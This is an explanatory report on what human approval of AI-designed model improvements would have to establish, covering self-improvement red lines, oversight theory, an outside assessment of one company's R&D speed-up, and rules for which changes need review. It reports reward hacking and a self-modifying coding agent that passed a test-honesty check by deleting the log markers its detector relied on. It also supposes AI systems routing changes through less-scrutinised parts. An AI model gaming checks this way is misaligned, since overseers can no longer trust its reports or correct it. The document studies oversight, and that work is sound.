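# What meaningful human approval of an AI-designed model improvement would have to establish

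## What is being approved, and who asks that humans approve it?

Companies that build large AI models now use those models to write training code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next model. Human approval is a proposed safeguard in which a person or group (the approver) would have to agree before such a change went ahead. A proposal is a change to a model, its training or the software around it that an AI system has designed and submitted for approval. If the approver agrees and the developer makes the change, the result is a successor model.

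### The 2024 red line

Scientists called for human approval of AI self-improvement at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together researchers from China and the West. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included the neural-network researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, along with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* lists limits that no AI system should cross. In the section on autonomous replication or improvement, the scientists wrote that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". The limit covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar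 or greater abilities".

On the second day they took the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. A year later, the World Economic Forum (2025) cited the Beijing statement in its own call for red lines and gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example.

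Nobody in either place spelled out what authorising would involve. The Beijing wording is short, and most of its terms are open:

- "Improve itself" could mean anything from a new model to a faster data loader or a better prompt. Legislators have since tried to draw the boundary, with results that "Which changes to an AI system need approval?" compares.
- "Similar or greater abilities" is a property of the finished system. Nobody knows for certain how able a new model will be before training it, so on a strict reading people learn whether the rule applied only after the point at which they needed to apply it.
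- "Approval" comes with no condition on what the human knows. Someone who agrees to everything unread has approved explicitly. Researchers noted in 2025 that the criteria were unclear, a problem for "How much must the approver understand?".
- "And assistance" asks for more than a signature, since a human has to contribute something to the work. How much is anyone's guess.

The scientists wrote that no system should be *able* to do this, so they are asking developers for a technical barrier as well as an approval procedure.

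The red line reflects a worry about recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, without any human intervention. The successor could then do the same, perhaps faster. Read literally, the definition excludes a case where an AI system does all the design, coding and testing and a person then clicks "approve", because a human intervened, even though the click changed nothing about the work. The Beijing scientists would presumably object that the human gave no assistance, but a rule that required only approval would allow it.

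### How developers build a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, which uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each token (a fragment of text) that could come next in a given text. Developers write a program that adjusts the weights rather than choosing them by hand.

In the first training run, usually called pretraining, that program feeds the network an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the network gave it. The resulting model continues text well and has learned a great deal about the world, but does not reliably follow instructions.

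Post-training, the training that comes after this first run, shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers may begin by showing the model examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task such as fixing a bug many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The grader can be a set of software tests, a person or another model. The model tends to do more of whatever the grader rewards, including unintended ways of getting a high score (reward hacking).

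Evaluations come next, and test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. The model is then released, often inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a control loop so that it can act as an agent. Between training and release, staff start using the new model at work, where outsiders can't see it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be helping to shape its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

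An AI system can propose a change at any of these points. In pretraining, it might suggest a different mix of data, a new network design or code that uses the same chips more efficiently. In post-training, it can write new tasks and new graders. This is more delicate because the grader determines what the model learns to do. It can also make an agent more capable by changing the scaffold, without changing any of the model's weights. Finally, it can change the evaluations, which alters the evidence people will use to judge later proposals.

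The human approver receives the code that makes up the change, results from trial runs, and the AI system's own written account of why the change should help. The results are mostly scores and curves, often from runs smaller than the one the approver is deciding about. The successor's weights are also available once training is over, but nobody can tell from them what the model will do.

The volume of AI-written code is already a difficulty. Press accounts of an essay that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026 disagree on how much of its code its model Claude writes, as the headlines of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* show. Anthropic itself claimed over 80% of the code merged in May. Both outlets report that human code review has become the bottleneck as a result.

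### How much of the work AI does now

Code is the easiest thing to count but probably the worst measure of research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, argued in a note that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job (Kwa, 2026). But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output in every economic model he tried. Kwa warns that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second human did.

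AI systems have also become good at repeating research. In one benchmark, a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. This benchmark does not test the very different skill of deciding which experiments to run.

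In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude carries the work under human supervision and the human "approves outputs". This is more or less the arrangement the Beijing scientists asked for, and by this estimate it is already in place for about a quarter of one company's AI research and development. But the phrase "approves outputs" doesn't specify how closely anyone looks before approving. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

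In the same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a human to step in. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

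### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These are the companies' own figures. The fullest outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Brinsa's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They used internal benchmark scores, training data and usage figures, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

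METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

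METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as also seeing no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. METR was not confident in this either, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in.

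The doubling is a tentative estimate. Most of the METR team accepted it, but not all. Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers it got 1.4. The index is weighted towards tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. In informal Slack polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed is not the same as the company's.

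Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, which is the largest obstacle for a reader. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a reply printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave everyone else with little evidence for testing METR's judgment.

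METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. People with full access to the data could not be sure whether the models had crossed the threshold.

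The most important finding for approval is that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR heard this from staff, along with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon count for more. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". This is consistent with the 26%, because AI can lead a piece of work under supervision without being able to do the decisive part alone, and a share of the work need not produce an equal share of the progress. The finding also suggests that people who approve work today may know more about it than the procedure requires. A researcher who chose the question, debated the method with the model and watched two attempts fail knows a good deal about the third. If the AI system takes over those earlier steps, the researcher can still approve the third attempt while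 knowing almost none of this.

The pace of new models would make that harder to repair. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Someone approving successor models would have faced a new one every month or two, as well as all the smaller changes that went into each.

### What the approver is asked to endorse

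In an invented but ordinary case, an AI agent proposes a new grader for the coding tasks in reinforcement learning. It submits a patch, a page of explanation, and a chart in which a small model trained with the new grader outperforms one trained with the old grader. If the approver agrees, the company will use the new grader in its next large training run.

The simplest claim in the package is that the successor will be better at programming. The approver accepts this claim, though the chart shows only that a much smaller model scored higher on one benchmark. The gain may not carry over to the larger model, or from the benchmark to real work.

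Approving a change also means approving its effects on alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. The package may not mention these effects. For example, a grader that passes any code that satisfies the tests will reward a model for special-casing the tests, and the model may carry that habit into other work. An approver who looks only at the chart is still approving that change in behaviour.

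The justification, the page explaining why the change works, also matters because the trial covered only a few conditions and the approver needs some reason to expect the same result elsewhere. If the agent writes that the new grader works because it catches more faulty solutions, the approver can expect it to work on a larger model too. But if the grader worked because its tasks happened to resemble the benchmark, the approver has no good reason to expect that, even though every number on the chart is correct.

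## What makes an approval more than a signature?

The person who signs off on the new grader can do so without checking any of the claims that come with it. People have supervised automated weapons, aircraft and welfare software for years, and philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have tried to say when that supervision is worth having. They mostly had in mind someone watching a running system, but much of what they ask for also applies to someone approving a new model.

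"Meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many states and campaigners wanted humans to keep it and nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the whole decision-making system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts. If either were different, its behaviour would change to match.
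- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may fairly hold them to account for its effects.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the decision they face), self-control and fitting intentions.

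The legal counterpart is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). It lists what an overseer must be able to do, and an approver would need most of the same abilities. Article 14 would not by itself require anyone to approve a training run, and it isn't in force yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

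### The power to refuse

Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where nobody acts on the overseer's decisions. For someone approving a successor model, refusal is a pseudo-option if the training run has already begun and the company would never halt it, or if the AI system can resubmit the same change under new descriptions until somebody agrees. Refusal is still a real option when it would waste months of computing, however unattractive that is, as long as the company would honour it.

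Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. Stopping a training run is fairly easy, since the developer can keep using the previous model. Reversal gets harder the longer the new model is in use. If staff have spent a month using it to write training code and generate data, withdrawing it leaves that work in place.

*Recital 73*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override. This is close to the technical barrier the Beijing scientists wanted. At a minimum, the agent that writes a proposal should not have the permissions needed to launch it.

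An approver can find out most of this in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who has a duty to check whether an aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do before they take it over. A pilot who skips the check and later can't avoid a collision may be responsible for skipping it. They also think designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. For a model improvement, that duty would fall on whoever builds the approval process.

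### Knowledge and responsibility in the same person

Epistemic access requires the overseer to know enough to recognise the risk and the action that would avert it, but not to have perfect knowledge. Article 14 similarly calls for overseers to understand a system's capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it never mentions the system's inputs. This would be a serious gap for someone approving a successor model, because the inputs include the training data and the grader. An approver who decides before training also has to judge the limitations of a model that doesn't exist yet.

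The tracing condition requires one person to have both the understanding and the responsibility, which a company can easily miss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has meaningful control, even though everyone acts in good faith. In an AI company, the researcher who ran the trials may know that the new grader has been used to train only one small model, while the executive who signs knows that she will answer for the release. Unless one of them knows both things, the approval fails the tracing condition.

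### Attention and motive

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it out. In their example, it fails when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Someone reading the fortieth proposal of the afternoon is in much the same position, and a deadline makes it worse.

An overseer can lack fitting intentions for ordinary reasons. Sterz and colleagues describe a human-resources manager who must pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them, but can correct it only by interviewing people who look weaker on paper. A research lead has a similar conflict if she approves changes to a model she must also ship by November. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly,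 but argues that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Article 14 has little on motive, but it calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking (see "Does AI assistance make human evaluators more accurate?"). For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A company could apply the same rule to successor models, but a second approver who signs after seeing the first signature may add very little.

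### Would the approver have refused a bad proposal?

None of these accounts specifies how much knowledge or power an approver needs. Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, because different settings need different amounts. The later sections rely on a more direct test, which is whether the approver would have refused the proposal if it had been bad.

The test has the same form as the idea behind tracking, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick held that you know something only if it is true, you believe it, and you would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an approver who responds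 to rising charts and fluent explanations may have a good record because most proposals are sound, but still approve a bad proposal that comes with a good chart.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let *f* be the share of proposals with a serious hidden flaw, *s* the probability that the approver passes a sound proposal, and *b* the probability that they pass a flawed one. Then

P(flawed | approved) = *f·b* / (*f·b* + (1 − *f*)·*s*).

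The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI-designed proposals. Suppose that 5% of proposals have a serious hidden flaw.

| Approver | Passes sound proposals | Passes flawed proposals | Refuses overall | Flawed share of approved proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Misses most flaws | 95% | 70% | about 6% | about 3.7% |
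| Catches most flaws | 95% | 10% | about 9% | about 0.6% |

If 50 of 1,000 proposals are flawed, an approver who misses most flaws might approve 35 of the 50, while one who catches most might approve 5. Approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is flawed by *b/s*, where *b* is the probability that the approver passes a flawed proposal and *s* is the probability that they pass a sound one. When the two probabilities are equal, approval carries no information about whether the proposal is flawed.

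The refusal rate is a poor guide to how well an approver screens changes. The coin-tosser refuses half of them and achieves nothing, while the two realistic approvers' refusal rates differ by only three percentage points. A company that reports how many changes its staff rejected therefore tells outsiders very little about whether they rejected the right ones.

Small risks also add up over many approvals. If a successor model includes 100 separately approved changes and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one change has a serious flaw is about 98% with the weaker approver and about 42% with the stronger one.

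To estimate *b*, a company could plant known flaws among real proposals. If an approver rejected all 29 planted flaws, chosen at random from the kind in question, the company could be 95% confident that the approver passes fewer than 10% of such flaws. The estimate covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant. An AI system that learns which proposals get approved could also get better at writing flawed ones that pass, which would make old estimates too optimistic.

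This test is a little more permissive than the view in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) that approving AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless. An approver who barely understands a proposal, but relies on a check that catches nine flaws in ten, does lower the risk. Somebody still needs a reason to trust that check for this kind of change, so some understanding is still necessary. "How much must the approver understand?" discusses how much.

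### Can required approval make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that they rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably, which the evidence mostly contradicts. Police in London, for example, judged facial-recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges do override risk scores, but their overrides typically make decisions harsher or more racially unequal.

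Green also claims that ineffective oversight does harm by making faulty systems look acceptable. In the example above, this could happen if the company, reassured by its approval step, became less careful about what its AI systems submit. Suppose the share of flawed proposals rose from 5% to 7%. With the approver who misses most flaws, about 5.3% of approved proposals would then be flawed, compared with 5% if the company had stayed as careful as before and had no approver.

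The approver may also end up taking the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%. Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, calls a person blamed this way a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human takes the blame and protects the system and the people who chose it.

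Sterz and colleagues reply that critics should not dismiss human oversight before working out what makes it effective, and point to cases where operators did catch errors. Green also mentions one, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. These cases show that oversight can work, but they give no reason to expect it to work in an AI company.

A better reply draws on Green's own proposal and distinguishes between kinds of decision. Green's criticism covers the judgment people exercise when an algorithm makes a particular prediction. He proposes instead that agencies make a written case, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that any human oversight has empirical support, and then submit this case to public review. Approving a successor model before training is rather like that earlier decision, but a reviewer approving the ninetieth patch of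 the week is much more like a judge glancing at a risk score, and Green's evidence applies almost as strongly there.

There is also some evidence that responsibility makes people check more. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it. A company that requires a written defence only for refusals would encourage its approvers to say yes.

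None of this answers Green's point that even perfect oversight can legitimise a system that should not exist. A reviewer could judge every proposal correctly even if no one had decided whether the company should let AI systems design their successors at all.

### Knowing and being answerable

To know that a proposal is good, an approver needs evidence that would have looked different if the proposal were bad. An approver is answerable for it if other people may demand an explanation and impose consequences. A company can quickly make someone answerable by putting their name on a form, even if they don't have that evidence.

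An article in the National Law Review proposes a similar approach, borrowing from financial regulation, where firms must name the people who supervise their automated systems. Firms would need documented human approval before a model modified itself or built its successor, and could make a senior person accountable for a highly autonomous system. That person would also need the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when to do so, both of which are harder to provide than a name.

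A person can be fully answerable for an approval that does nothing to reduce the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the result. In the table above, approval by coin toss leaves the risk at 5%.

It is harder to say how much blame an ignorant approver deserves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention. Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this view, an approver who could not have discovered a flaw is not morally responsible for letting it through, even if the company fires them. An approver who could have read the evidence but chose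 not to is more blameworthy, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because they chose to drink.

People who lack a real choice may not feel responsible. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those with a meaningful choice. These self-reports don't show which group would have prevented more crashes. But they suggest that a company can't rely on a signature to create the sense of responsibility that is supposed to make the approver check more carefully.

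## Which changes to an AI system need approval?

An approver can be accountable only for the changes they are sent, so a developer first has to decide which changes need approval. If every AI-written change went to one person, they would spend most of their time on prompt edits and bug fixes and would probably miss an important change. A narrower rule lets the approver review each change more carefully, but some important changes will go ahead without review.

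### What an AI system can change

The phrase "improve itself" is hard to apply because an AI system has several parts, and because most changes that AI systems now propose affect a later model rather than the one proposing them.

| Part changed | Example | Is it an improvement of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An agent runs extra training on its own weights | Yes, in the plainest sense, if the training helps |
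| Training data | It writes thousands of new practice problems | Only of a successor that trains on them |
| Reward signal | It writes a new grader for coding tasks | Only of a successor, which may also learn different habits |
| Architecture | It redesigns how the network's layers connect | Usually only of a successor, since the old weights may no longer fit |
| Low-level code | It speeds up a routine that multiplies matrices | Only if the developer puts the saved time to use |
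| Scaffold | It gives itself a better tool for editing files | Yes, if "system" includes the software around the model |
| Prompts and memory | It leaves itself a note after failing a task | Yes, on the same condition, though perhaps only for similar tasks |

Read strictly, a rule about an AI system improving *itself* would cover the first row and perhaps the last two. It would miss the new grader, which could matter far more than a note in memory. The Beijing scientists avoided this gap by also covering the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.

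*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) separates improving a product from improving the research process behind it. An AI system that makes training cheaper has improved the product, but the next improvement may be as hard to find as before. In recursive self-improvement, the system also gets better at finding improvements. The same change can do both, and it may take months to find out whether it did.

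### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A person supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scorer tests each version, and the better versions become starting points for more edits. Google DeepMind used it on a kernel (a small routine that runs directly on the chips) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the multiplication, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

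Gemini models had therefore helped to make Gemini faster to train. But with the same data and the same number of training steps, the old kernel would have produced much the same model. Whether a successor became more capable depends on whether Google spent the saved time on more training or experiments. The two percentages also imply that this kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes the gains as moderate and reports that feeding them back into the next version took months.

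The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changed the scaffold but not the model's weights. It started with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the software picked an agent from an archive and had it rewrite its own code in response to logs of its past failures. The new agent joined the archive if it still worked. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, up from 20% at the start. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had started producing several solutions and choosing between them.

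The model did not change, but the agent that people would deploy could do two and a half times as many of the tasks, so an approver would learn little from a description of this as "no change to the model". There was also a warning in a side experiment, where the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have run tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score without fixing this behaviour, by removing the log markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

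### Drawing the line by compute

Compute is attractive as a legal threshold because developers can measure it precisely and know roughly how much a training run will need before they start. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose this threshold as a stand-in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

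The one-third rule determines who has legal duties, but it does not require anyone to approve anything. It also does not help much when a developer improves its own model, because the guidelines treat whatever the original provider does after the first large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much the model changes.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description.

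The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is much stricter. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written the safety rules. The ban would apply to changes of any size, even a ten-minute fine-tune to fix a formatting error. Both bills were still in committee when The Standard reported on them.

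A compute threshold works poorly for both documented cases. The Darwin Gödel Machine used no compute to train its model, although running the agents cost a good deal. AlphaEvolve's kernel does essentially the same arithmetic in less time, so the number of operations doesn't change. A better training algorithm could reduce that number and put a more capable model below the threshold. Compute is a reasonable basis for deciding which developers should have an approval process, but a poor one for deciding which changes go through it.

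### Measured gains and small steps

A company could instead require approval when a change makes the system noticeably more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, requires an updated safety report for a model covered by the EU AI Act if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". One example is a model whose "capabilities materially change through further post-training". Another is a change in how OpenAI uses the model or connects it to the company's systems, which could cover a new scaffold.

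OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that would soon be out of date, but it could apply repeatedly if a company always has a new model a few weeks away. OpenAI also sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same change qualifies.

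Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic has since dropped these numerical thresholds and rebuilt the policy around periodic risk reports.

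The six-month trigger dealt with a problem that any threshold for single changes will have. Suppose each of *n* changes multiplies some measure of performance by 1 + *g*. Together they multiply it by (1 + *g*)ⁿ, and for 100 changes of 1% each,

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7.

If only gains above 5% needed approval, a hundred successive gains of 1% could make the system 2.7 times as good without a person approving any of them. Seventy would be enough to double it. This could happen without anyone hiding anything, because most engineering progress comes from small improvements.

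The real total could be lower because some improvements overlap. A hundred 1% gains that added rather than compounded would give a factor of 2 instead of 2.7. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time matches the size of gain in the example, but 99 more like it couldn't come from the same kernel, which takes up only a twentieth of the run. The total could also be higher if two changes work better together than apart. Small gains are also hard to detect. If an agent solves half the tasks on a 500-task benchmark, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point gain would be hard to distinguish from chance.

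A simple fix is to compare each version with the last one a person approved, not with the version just before it. With a 10% limit on the total gain, the tenth change of 1% would trigger a review, and the approver would look at all ten together. OpenAI's wording partly reflects this approach, since it refers to what has changed "since the last update". The developer still has to decide which changes to group together, a problem similar to defining a "contribution" for a comprehension audit (see "How much must the approver understand?").

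Grouping changes does not solve the problem of timing, because a developer can measure the gain in capability only after making the change, at least on a small scale. US medical-device regulators address this problem by approving some planned changes in advance (see "Should people approve the training plan or the trained model?"). A more basic objection to using capability as the criterion is that a harmful change may not raise it. For example, a grader that teaches a model to cheat on tests might leave the model's real ability unchanged.

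### Naming the parts that always need approval

Knowing which part of the system a proposal would change is often enough to decide whether it needs approval, without running anything. The company might list its graders, evaluations, monitoring software and agents' permissions, and require approval for any change to them, however small. Under this rule, the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment would have needed approval to remove the log markers. The new grader for coding tasks would also have needed approval, even if its author called it a bug fix.

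The Human Control Over AI Act, a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). It would also stop a model from altering its core objectives, its containment or its shutdown controls unless a human is involved.

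Lists like these have gaps, because changing one part of an AI system can have the same effect as changing another. A note in an agent's memory can alter its aims as effectively as a new system prompt. A scaffold that retries each task ten times could raise the system's ability without changing anything on the list. If an AI system learned that changes to graders were reviewed closely and changes to data were not, it might get the same effect through the data. It could do this without scheming, just as people under a deadline take the route with less paperwork.

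Even so, I expect a list of parts to catch more of the dangerous small changes than a rule based on compute or measured gain, because any change to a listed part needs approval, whatever its size. The list works best for the parts that produce evidence. If an AI system can alter the tests without approval, every later approval based on those tests is less reliable.

### Purpose and effect

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would set limits according to what people use a model for. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build more advanced successors. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek business press report, regulators could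 extend the wait, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

A rule based on purpose would cover a change to a kernel, grader or scaffold if the aim was a more capable model. It would also give people time to test the new model before it helped develop the next one. But one project can have two purposes. Research on how a model represents its goals could make its successor both safer and more capable, and whoever labels the project chooses which rule applies.

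Which AI systems a rule covers depends on how it defines the effect, as Khanna's public statements show. In mid-September, the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) quoted him as wanting to ban AI that "is able to improve itself and exceed human capability". Two weeks later, IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* gave the target as "AI that can train itself", which he said nobody could yet build. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* describes AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself in 2025 but did not train itself or exceed human capability, so it fits only some of these descriptions. On 29 September the bill was still a plan, and Stan had not seen its text.

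### Do precise rules miss the risk?

Researchers who work on these systems doubt whether anyone can write a good definition. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response.

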